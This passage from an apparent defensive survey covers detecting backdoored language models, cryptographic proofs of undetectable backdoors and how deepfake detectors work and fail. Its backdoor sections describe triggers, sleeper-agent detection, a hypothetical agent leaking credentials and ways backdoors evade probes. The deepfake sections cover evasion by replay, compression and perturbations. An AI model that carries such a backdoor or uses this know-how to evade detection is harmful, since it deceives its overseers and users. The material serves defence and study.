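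Their own method takes a reference model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models differ. Prompts that set off the Harry Potter backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy, triggering prompts scored only 7.0 and near misses 3.7. The researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers in their test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A smaller collection might not.

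Triggers defined by their meaning remain difficult to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers, for example that the year is 2028, from the harmful behaviour alone. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates than beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites linear probes that detected when a test model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. The review warns that the probes may not work on other models or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade them.

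Experience with older kinds of AI suggests that progress will be slow. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, a programme that tested many detection methods in competitive rounds. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster but worked best on small models. They call language models an unsolved security challenge. They also found that clean models can contain "natural trojans", shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass, so a scanner may flag a real weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with.

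### Fixed test prompts

A company that uses a model through an online service cannot run any of these searches on the weights, but it can ask the same set of questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. Answers vary even when the model has not changed, so the company should ask each question several times to establish the normal range before it treats a difference as a change in the model.

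*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines such questions with a measure of how far the meaning of each answer has moved. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives on one known backdoored model. It leaves tests on more than 1,000 responses, other models and other types of backdoor to further work, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work in general.

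Fixed prompts are good for detecting that a model has changed, but they rarely show why, because a routine update can also change its answers. They also miss any backdoor whose trigger is not in the prompts. Including different dates, user names and file paths would have caught the agent that leaks credentials in 2026, but no test set can include every possible trigger.

### Backdoors that no test can find

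Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no test can detect every backdoor.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell a secret service that slightly changes an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Let *h* be an honestly trained model, *h*′ the backdoored one, and *D* any test that runs in a practical amount of time and outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

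|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that the test is almost exactly as likely to suspect the honest model as the backdoored one. What this guarantees depends on what the test can examine. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a black-box test can only ask the model questions, whereas a white-box test also has every weight and the training data.

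The black-box theorem applies to every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The dishonest company adds a component that checks whether an application contains a valid digital signature. If it doesn't, the model answers exactly as before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the component would stay hidden from someone who inspects the weights.

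The white-box theorem is much stronger, but it applies to far fewer models. One version concerns Random Fourier Features, a training method that produces a model of this form:

*h*(**x**) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(**g**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)))

An honest company picks the numbers in each **g**ᵢ at random and then learns the weights *w*ᵢ from the data. The dishonest company follows the same procedure but picks the **g**ᵢ from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Adding the key to an application shifts the value inside each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and changes the decision from "reject" to "approve". Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The spectral test cannot detect the tampering because the training data is clean.

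These theorems describe what an attacker can do in principle, and several conditions limit how far they apply to the models that companies buy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box results cover only networks with a single layer of this kind, whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later extension to language models relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. The attacker must also control the training itself, so publishing poisoned web pages is not enough. The secret key may also give less of an advantage than it seems to, because *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can manipulate the Random Fourier Features model even more effectively than its holder can.

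Some of these conditions are becoming less restrictive. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that certain deep networks can contain a backdoor that no test can detect, even with full (white-box) access to the model and unlimited computing power. The networks must start with a fixed random layer, take whole numbers as inputs, and respond to changes in a controlled way. The backdoor's key lets its holder make two different inputs look nearly the same to the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern image classifiers. It shows that the backdoors evade selected defences but does not prove that they evade all defences.

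*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) identifies a limit on backdoors that attackers install only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from *m* labelled examples, a defender with *m* such examples can use the same training to learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too complex to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. However, defenders usually have no examples of the trigger until an attack is discovered, so the result is more useful after an incident than for checking a model before buying it.

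### What a buyer can check

The theorem implies that no inspection of a finished model can certify to a buyer that it is free of backdoors. Scanning is still useful, because most attackers are unlikely to use advanced cryptography when a malicious pickle file is enough. A clean scan rules out some known kinds of tampering, and its value beyond that depends on who trained the model.

| What the buyer wants to know | With the weights in hand | Through a hosted service |
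|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that the developer released? | A hash or signature gives a firm answer | Only the provider can check |
| Will loading it run hidden code? | A scanner catches many cases | The provider takes this risk |
| Does it respond to a secret trigger? | Trigger reconstruction finds some | The buyer can only try likely triggers |
| Has it changed since last month? | Comparing hashes gives a firm answer | Fixed test prompts reveal some changes |
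| Was its training data clean? | Unknown without the data | Unknown without the data |

A buyer who has the weights is much better able to detect tampering, but has to do the checking. A customer of a hosted service relies on the provider's honesty and competence, and might reasonably ask for advance notice of updates and a version that doesn't change.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't depend on detection. A supplier could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed training procedure, but the buyer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers, and the proof takes far more computation than the training. The buyer could train the model a little further, but they show how to build backdoors that survive this. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the results can cancel a small secret change to that input if the attacker doesn't know how much noise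 to expect.

An easier option for agents is to use the tool-call rules from the previous section, which apply whatever made the agent request the call. *SilentCall* inspects the calls themselves for this reason. A rule that credentials may never leave the company would stop the leak in 2026 even if nobody had found the trigger. But insecure code or bad advice from a backdoored model would still get through, as a false summary would.

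If a scan finds a backdoor, the buyer should probably replace the model instead of trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them, made some backdoors harder to detect. The replacement should come from a different source or from a copy that predates the tampering, because downloading the same file again would restore the backdoor.

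## What deepfake analysis looks for

In a deepfake attack, the attacker uses a model to make audio, images or video in which a person seems to say or do something they did not. The defender can examine only the result, often as a compressed copy.

### Types of deepfake

A face swap replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the pose and expression of the original footage. Facial re-enactment keeps the person's identity but changes the movement, so that an actor's expressions control the target's face. Lip-syncing tools generate matching mouth movements from a speech recording alone. *Why Fake?* (2026) treats lip-syncing as a separate type, but *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) counts it as re-enactment. In fully synthetic media, a model generates the whole face or scene, and the person shown may not exist. Surveys such as *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*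 (2026) also list attribute editing, which changes features such as age or hair colour.

Criminals can clone a voice with a text-to-speech program, which reads typed words in the target's voice, or a voice-conversion program, which makes a live speaker sound like the target. A caller can combine a converted voice with a face swap in a video meeting.

### Three questions that need separate answers

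Most detectors test only whether AI made or altered a recording. An organisation usually cares more about whether the recording is deceptive and whether it comes from the person it is attributed to.

| Case | Made by AI? | Deceptive? | The person claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uses a beauty filter on a video call | Partly | Not in a way that matters to the meeting | Yes |
| A thief plays a recording of a customer's voice to her bank | No | Yes | The voice is hers, but she is not calling |
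| A customer who has lost his speech uses an authorised copy of his own voice | Yes | No | Yes |

If the organisation treated "AI" as meaning "fraud", even a perfect AI detector would give the wrong result in all three cases. Real detectors can also get the first question wrong. *Deceptive Beauty* (2025) found that beauty filters affected two detectors in opposite ways, and warns that a filter can make a real face score as fake or help a deepfake pass as real.

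Sometimes it is unclear whether a recording counts as fake. A neural codec is a program that uses a trained network to compress sound and rebuild it. Some messaging and calling services could use one to save bandwidth, but speech generators use the same technology to produce their output. Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* that researchers can reasonably label real speech rebuilt by a codec as either genuine or fake.

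### Where organisations run the analysis

| Place | What the software receives | What the organisation needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer onboarding | A selfie video and a photo of an identity document | Is the document's owner in front of the camera? |
| Call centre | Compressed telephone audio | Is the caller the account holder? |
| Job interview | A long video call | Is the person on screen the one who would do the job? |
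| Payment approval | A call from an apparent manager | Did the manager approve this payment? |
| Uploaded evidence | A finished file, such as a photo of a damaged car | Does the file show what happened? |

In the first four places, the organisation can usually ask the person to do something. An insurer that receives a finished photo cannot, but it has more time to examine the file. An organisation may have to approve a payment within minutes, and mistakes are expensive. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely reported case in which an employee transferred 25 million US dollars after a video call with a deepfake finance chief.

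### Substituting the camera feed

An impostor can hold a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to a real camera. The camera records the paper, glass or rubber along with the face, so an image check can look for traces of those materials.

In camera-feed substitution, the impostor replaces the signal from the camera or microphone with other media. (The industry calls this an "injection attack", though it is unrelated to prompt injection.) The usual tool is a virtual camera, a program that a browser or meeting app treats as a webcam. According to Firc and colleagues, someone with a consumer graphics card and one public photo can run a live face swap this way without breaking into any server. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against fakes held up to a camera, does not cover camera-feed substitution, so a certificate under that standard does not show that a product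 can stop this attack.

Image analysis alone is not enough because the substituted video may be a genuine recording of the customer, with no trace of AI. The bank would also have to check where the video came from. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Virtual camera detection* by requesting changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate several times, then recording what it delivers and how long each change takes.

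In one example, a real camera took at least 50 times as long as a virtual one to make four of six size changes, because it had to adjust hardware. When the test requested a height of 640 pixels, the real camera delivered it, but the virtual one delivered 360 and stayed there. Device names were less useful, since most attackers had hidden or changed them. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the cameras' responses to these requests, which vary a lot between browsers and devices.

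An attacker who knows this test could try to imitate a real camera's delays. Some honest people use virtual cameras, for example to blur their background, so a bank might ask anyone who uses one to switch to their ordinary camera before treating them as a suspect.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require organisations that verify identities remotely to look for signs such as a virtual camera, a device emulator or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed, and to analyse the submitted media for forgery. NIST also recommends authenticating the camera where possible.

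### Traces of generation and blending

A face swap has a boundary where the generated face meets the real frame, usually near the jaw and hairline. Colour, sharpness or skin texture may change abruptly there. The two areas may also have different compression histories, which software can look for by compressing the frame again and subtracting the result:

*E* = |*I* − *I*′|

Here *I* is the original frame, *I*′ is the recompressed one, and *E* is the difference at each pixel. If *E* is much higher around the mouth than on the rest of the face, someone may have edited the mouth.

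Heavy compression blurs the boundary between a swapped face and the rest of the image, and makes the processing history of the two areas more similar. *SAVe* (2026) found that three detectors that look for these traces were worse at recognising fakes from another collection when trained on heavily compressed video. Better face swaps have smoother boundaries and fully synthetic images have none, so a detector that relies on the boundary may miss both.

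Frequency analysis looks for patterns that are hard to see in the picture. It separates gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies), such as a shadow across a cheek, from rapid changes between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). Many generators compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it to a full image. *S^2F-Net* (2026) explains that this enlargement does not accurately reproduce the fine detail of a photograph and can leave a checkerboard pattern.

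JPEG compression and resizing remove fine detail first. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) still found one high-frequency trace, though weaker, at a JPEG quality setting of 60. But in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), common processing erased another generator's trace, and one detector had learned to recognise JPEG compression instead of signs of generation. Many detectors were built on older generators, which leave fixed high-frequency patterns. Diffusion models, newer generators that make images by gradually removing noise, lack these patterns.

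### Changes over time and the pulse

A fake can look convincing in every frame but change unnaturally between frames. For example, the jaw may vary slightly in width or the skin tone may flicker. To detect this, software tracks one face through the video and passes measurements from successive frames to a network that keeps a running memory of earlier ones. Video compression can smooth out small flickers or add its own. *Why Fake?* notes that videos from recent diffusion models are more stable over time, which leaves this method less to detect.

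Pulse detectors look for the slight changes in facial skin colour that occur with each heartbeat. A generated face should lack this rhythm. But earlier research cited in *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) showed that a face swap can inherit a real pulse from the underlying footage.

Harraq and Aldwairi also tested whether such detectors respond to a pulse. In fakes made by animating a still photo, colour changes in the background were as useful for detection as those in the face. The strongest signal was above 4 cycles a second, an impossible heart rate of more than 240 beats a minute. With an artificial pulse added, 2.5% of the fakes passed as real, compared with 2.0% without it. Removing the fastest colour changes raised the pass rate to 97%. The detector was evidently responding to flicker introduced by the generator. Heavy compression weakened this flicker, and a generator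 that produced less of it would probably escape detection without simulating a heartbeat.

Other detectors use behaviour, such as where a person looks during a conversation. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) warns that its method could wrongly flag people with a squint or social differences that affect their gaze. Employers should be particularly careful about using this signal in job interviews.

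### Speech that does not match the lips

When someone replaces the speech in a video, the new sounds may not fit the visible mouth movements. A simple check measures whether the speech and lips are in sync. Retalking tools defeat this check by generating mouth movements that match the new speech.

Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, look for smaller errors in how the mouth forms each sound. One network turns the sound at each moment into a list of numbers, **a**, and another does the same for a close-up of the mouth, **v**. The detector then combines four lists:

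[**a**, **v**, **a** × **v**, |**a** − **v**|]

The detector multiplies and subtracts the lists item by item. If **a** is (0.9, 0.1) and **v** is (0.8, 0.7), the products are (0.72, 0.07) and the differences are (0.1, 0.6), so the first items agree well but the second do not. It makes this comparison throughout a two-second clip before producing a score, because averaging the sound and the picture separately could hide a brief mismatch.

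Compression can blur the mouth, and a poor connection can delay the sound of a genuine call. Dubbing also creates a mismatch between lips and speech, so a positive result does not establish that anyone meant to deceive. The method was less accurate on videos made with a retalking tool that it had not encountered in training.

### Voice features

A typical voice detector starts with a network that has learned general patterns from a large amount of speech. This network turns the recording into a series of lists of numbers, and a small classifier uses these to score the recording as genuine or synthetic. One useful clue is the distortion a speech generator leaves in its final stage, when it turns the model's output into sound.

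Neural codecs can leave the same distortion in real speech. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors often mistook genuine speech compressed this way for a fake. The worst affected had learned to treat signs of a codec as signs of a deepfake. To prevent this, the researchers trained a detector on pairs of original and compressed recordings, minimising:

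classification error + 0.7 × difference between the two recordings' number lists

The second term penalises the detector for treating the two versions differently, so the detector should learn to ignore the codec. However, a new codec or voice generator may leave distortions the detector was not trained on.

Playing a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker and re-recording it can also hide a fake, probably because it removes the subtle traces that detectors use, according to *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025). *ReplayFactor* (2026) addresses this by training a detector to recognise signs of replay as well as synthesis. This would also help a bank detect a thief who plays it a genuine recording. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) uses several microphones to measure the difference between how a loudspeaker and a human vocal tract radiate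 sound, but a bank cannot do this with an ordinary phone call.

### Classifiers built on large pretrained models

Developers can also build an image detector on a general-purpose model trained on a huge collection of images. They leave that model unchanged, use it to turn each image into a list of numbers, and train a small classifier to tell real images from generated ones using those lists.

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, investigated which signal these classifiers use. They added noise to real photos and had a diffusion model rebuild them. Most copies showed the same content as the original, but the classifier's scores moved towards "fake" as the model rebuilt more of the image. The classifier was therefore not relying on visible mistakes such as a sixth finger. The differences it relied on were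 mainly at low and middle frequencies, which compression and resizing affect less than fine detail.

This probably explains why the classifiers also work better on images from new generators. One trained on images from a single generator still detected those from nine others, although less reliably for Adobe's Firefly. Strong blur or noise made it miss more fakes. These tests used wholly generated images, and a face edit may leave much less evidence. *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Collins, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a similar model to faces and describes the clues in individual frames as weakest in speech-driven re-enactment.

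### Live challenges

In a live challenge, the person must do something unpredictable, such as turn their head or cover their mouth. A recording made beforehand can't respond, but completing the action proves little because a live face swap copies the impostor's movements. The challenge is more useful for making the swap produce visible errors that a detector can find.

Firc and colleagues tested this in 108 sessions with six volunteers and two face-swap programs. Volunteers sat still for the first two seconds of each session, then performed actions in random order. The table gives the AUROC for the frames recorded during each kind of action.

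| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions together | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Averaging the scores from all the actions in a session raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.988. With only six volunteers, most differences between individual actions could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect. This may be because FaceFusion was using a mask that keeps a hand in front of the swapped face, but the researchers did not test the program without the mask. NIST requires random cues when staff supervise a remote identity check, and one of its two examples is moving an object in front of the face. An organisation that relied on that cue alone might gain little against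 FaceFusion.

Genuine users also completed actions faster, with a median time of 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.0 for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion. However, a slow connection could cause a similar delay for a genuine user, and faster hardware would reduce the delay for an attacker. Compression may also hide the errors that a challenge causes. The full system wrongly rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, and a real service would also need an alternative for people who cannot perform the movements.

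### From a ten-second clip to a decision

Suppose a bank receives a ten-second selfie video from someone opening an account and checks it with the method that Benhama, Allili and Hamadene (2026) describe in *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling*. The scores and the bank's rules in this example are invented.

1. The software converts the clip to 25 frames a second, which gives 250 frames.
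2. It finds the face in each frame, follows it through the clip and resizes each close-up to fit 224 × 224 pixels.
3. It calculates 68 measurements per frame: 18 of colour and light, 24 of texture, 14 of facial geometry and 12 related to compression and blending.
4. It groups the frames into windows of 20 and starts a new window every 10 frames. This gives (250 − 20) / 10 + 1 = 24 overlapping windows.
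5. A network processes the frames of each window in order and gives the window a score between 0 and 1. Here, 18 windows score 0.2, and six consecutive windows score 0.9.
6. The bank combines the 24 scores into one.

A simple average gives (18 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.9) / 24 = 0.375. With a threshold of 0.5, the clip would pass, even though 2.8 seconds of it look highly suspicious. Collins and colleagues also take a simple average, using scores from 32 single frames spaced evenly through a video. Averaging works well when a fake has faults throughout, but it may miss a brief one.

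The bank could instead use the highest window score, but this would increase false alarms. If each of the 24 windows had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a genuine clip would have a 21% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁴). Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. As a compromise, the bank averages the highest quarter of the scores. The average is 0.9, above the bank's threshold of 0.8 for this measure, so the bank holds the application for review.

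The reviewer watches the suspicious 2.8 seconds and sees the edge of the face slip as the applicant turns. The camera check also shows that the device did not change its picture size when requested. Neither sign is conclusive, but they come from different sources, so the reviewer asks the applicant to visit a branch. If the camera had behaved normally and the high scores had coincided with a reflection in the applicant's glasses, the reviewer might have asked for another video instead.

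### Why 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance

A detector's score depends on the examples in its training data. Suppose half of those examples were fake, and 90% of the clips that scored about 0.9 were fake. If only a share *r* of the bank's applications are fake, the probability *p* that a clip with score *s* is fake follows from:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *r* / (1 − *r*)

With *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.001, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.009, so the chance that the clip is fake is about 0.9%. This is nine times the chance for an average application, so the alarm is useful, but it would not justify accusing the applicant of fraud.

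Even this correction is reliable only if the bank's clips otherwise resemble the training examples. Harraq and Aldwairi found that colour-based detectors trained on one collection classified over 99% of the genuine videos in another as fake. The detectors had largely learned to recognise where a video came from, so adjusting for the number of fakes would not correct their scores.

An analyst therefore needs to know how often the detector is wrong on similar media. NIST requires organisations that check identities to test their image-analysis software on genuine and forged media. On request, they must give the organisations that rely on them details of the forgeries tested and the share missed. The tests should include unfamiliar fakes. *VIGIL* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2026) uses five levels of difficulty, from images made by the generators used in training to social media images made by unknown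 methods.

The analyst also needs evidence that someone can check. Some detectors use a language model to explain their results, but an explanation such as "unnatural skin" may be vague or invented. VIGIL first chooses which parts of the face to examine, then gives its language model separate frequency and pixel measurements for each part. The analyst can at least compare the named part with the rest of the face. The original file, device records and account history can provide further evidence. For the customer with the authorised synthetic voice, the decisive evidence may be a note on his account that he uses one.

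## Where deepfake detection fails

Most published error rates for deepfake detectors used to come from fakes that researchers had made themselves, often with outdated tools. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used media that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free, non-profit checking service that opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to everyone in September. Users submitted files and links or tagged the service's automated account on X, and the researchers added posts that X's volunteer fact-checkers had flagged. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items, mainly by tracing them to their sources, and left out any they couldn't identify as real or fake.

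The researchers ran nine open detectors on this material and on the test data from each detector's original publication. They also tested 22 commercial systems, in the versions available in December 2024.

| Medium | Open detectors, original tests (AUROC) | Open detectors, 2024 material (AUROC) | Best commercial system (AUROC) | Best commercial system (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
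| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUROC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the figures in their table imply about 41% for video. A detector whose AUROC falls by half from a perfect score of 1 does no better than guessing, which gives 0.5.

No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, the minimum the researchers think a trained analyst should achieve. When the best image system flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

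The collection is probably harder to classify than everyday media, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. But the audio results may overstate the accuracy of commercial detectors, because when the source of a clip was unclear, the labellers called it fake only if they could hear signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Retraining the open detectors on 60% of the collection greatly improved their accuracy. The best reached 75% on the remaining video and 86% on the remaining audio, close to the commercial systems. Much of the commercial systems' advantage may therefore have come from newer training data.

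### Thirty-six image detectors in 2026

Those commercial versions are now two years old. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) compared 36 current systems on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 real. The fakes include live face swaps, stills from video generators, selfies with only the face replaced, and real photographs that a phone's AI had edited. Most of the images are small, with 78 measuring at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

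The systems were five commercial services, 24 open detectors, and seven general-purpose AI models that the researchers asked for a verdict. The table gives a selection, with counts calculated from the published rates. Every system used a threshold of 0.5.

| System | Type | Fakes missed, of 79 | Real images flagged, of 21 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 1 (and no verdict on another) | 3 | 0.979 |
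| Reality Defender | Commercial | 13 | 2 | 0.890 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 51 | 0 | 0.923 |
| Hive | Commercial | 55 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 59 | 0 | 0.702 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 38 | 1 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose | 51 | 0 | 0.791 |
| GLM-5.2 | General-purpose | 8 | 21 | 0.470 |
| DRCT | Open | 51 | 2 | 0.866 |
| dima806_ai_vs_real | Open | 0 | 19 | 0.655 |

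The last detector in the table has an accuracy of 81%, only slightly above the 79% it would get by labelling every image fake. The AUROCs of TruthScan and Hive show that they usually give fakes higher scores than real images, but at a threshold of 0.5 they miss about two-thirds of the fakes. A customer could probably get much better results with a lower threshold, after testing it on their own images.

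Deshmukh and colleagues describe their collection as a stress test, so its error rates shouldn't be read as rates in ordinary use. It also has only 21 real images, so a system that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-positive rate of about 13%.

### A detector that keeps learning

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) is the best reply to the claim that detectors can't keep up. Miyachi and Uys both work for BitMind, the company that built the detector they tested.

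In BitMind's open competition, some participants supply new fakes and earn more when these fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round takes the whole reward. BitMind then develops the winning designs into its product. A new generator can enter the competition within hours of its release, whereas a conventional developer might wait for the next research dataset.

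To see whether this helps, Miyachi and Uys ran successive versions on the same recent fakes and matching real media.

| Version | Images (AUROC) | Video (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version had not been trained on any output from the generators in this test, while the later versions had been trained on other output from them. The table therefore shows how much performance an outdated detector regains after an update, but not how well the updated detector would perform on a new generator.

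A second test comes closer to that, using 16,068 images and 17,039 videos that competitors made between late June and 8 July, after BitMind had stopped changing the April version. That version flagged 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos. The test included no authentic media, so it gives no false-positive rate.

The results on the 2024 collection are less encouraging. With the threshold set to flag 1% of authentic items, the April 2026 version caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. Frequent updates seem to help with new generators, but much of what circulates online is difficult to detect for other reasons. Miyachi and Uys, who report these figures, also acknowledge an outside audit that found low detection rates in practice.

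### What a high benchmark score measures

A detector can also score well because the test is easy. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well a linear classifier, about the simplest kind, could detect deepfakes using the output of unchanged general-purpose models. These models had learned from ordinary video, images or speech, without any training to spot deepfakes.

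The speech result is an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. Guessing gives 50%. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the simple classifier's improvement over guessing as a share of the best specialist detector's improvement.

| Benchmark | Measure | Simple classifier | Best specialist | Share of the lead over guessing |
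|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video (AIGVDBench) | AUROC | 0.885 | 0.898 | 97% |
| Faces (Celeb-DF++) | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.830 | 90% |
| Speech (ASVspoof 2019) | Equal error rate | 4.8% | 4.0% | 98% |

Pagon and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks depends largely on a general understanding of images or sound, not forensic understanding. That may go too far, because the similar classifier that Cozzolino and colleagues studied responded to differences introduced by the generator itself. A general-purpose model may therefore pick up forensic evidence without being trained to. The figures also come from whichever layer of each model did best on the test, which slightly overstates the simple classifier's performance. Even so, a specialist detector that beats it by one or two points hasn't demonstrated much. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor how its detector compares with a simple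 classifier of this kind.

Test scores can mislead developers too. In *PairCLIP-SWA*, Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) saved several versions of a detector during training and scored each on a validation set, the data developers use to choose which version to release. The version with the highest validation score, 98.43%, was 88.85% accurate on 10,905 other images and labelled 21.1% of the genuine photographs as fake. The version with the lowest validation score was 94.76% accurate on the same images.

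### New generators

Detectors can handle some new image generators much better than others. BitMind's detector had an AUROC of at least 0.999 for 18 of the 21 generators tested, but only 0.856 for one called Hourglass. Hourglass creates pixels directly, while many of the others first create a compressed version and then expand it, so the detector may have learned to detect traces of the expansion. Miyachi and Uys offer this explanation cautiously because the detector had no difficulty with Imagen 3, which they place in the same pixel-based tradition.

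Pagon and colleagues found that their classifiers did better on generators whose output resembled the fakes in the training data, and worse on those whose output was closer to the real examples. The video classifier had an AUROC of 0.63 for the generator Wan and 1.00 for the one it had trained on. A classifier can therefore have a high average score across many generators and still miss fakes from the one a particular criminal uses.

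### Compression and resizing

Miyachi and Uys also tested face swaps after ordinary processing, and compared their results with published ones for SBI, an older open detector.

| Processing | BitMind (AUROC) | SBI (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| JPEG compression | 0.855 | 0.747 |
| Shrinking to 128 pixels | 0.799 | 0.361 |

SBI scored 0.361, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the shrunken fakes as less likely to be fake than the real images. Detectors can also mistake real photographs for fakes. Nakib and colleagues warn that a detector trained without degraded real photographs can learn to treat poor quality as a sign of AI, which would disadvantage customers with old phones.

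### Deliberate changes to an image

An attacker can also make small changes to a fake to confuse detectors. RAID, a public test set, contains images altered to fool seven detectors, none of them BitMind's. The alterations still worked on BitMind's detector, whose AUROC fell from 0.969 on unaltered images to 0.894, 0.821 and 0.695 as the changes became stronger. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of fakes it caught fell from 71% to 11%.

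### Partial fakes

Many detectors are built on the assumption that a fake file is fake throughout. In the 2024 collection, open detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and 17% less accurate when the manipulation was somewhere other than a face. After retraining, the gap for videos with mixed faces fell to 17%, but the gap for non-face manipulation grew to 35%.

BitMind's detector had similar difficulty with images in which AI had filled in only one area. It missed about half of the fakes from four tools that make such images, although its AUROC for them was about 0.98 or higher. The small fake area raised the score, but often not past the threshold. An insurer checking a photograph of a car with one fake dent faces this problem, and a lower threshold for such claims might solve part of it.

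### Unfamiliar languages and people

Even after retraining, the audio detectors in the study by Chandra and colleagues were 7% less accurate on languages other than English. Background music, which anyone can add to a recording, lowered accuracy by 18% and made the detectors miss many more fakes.

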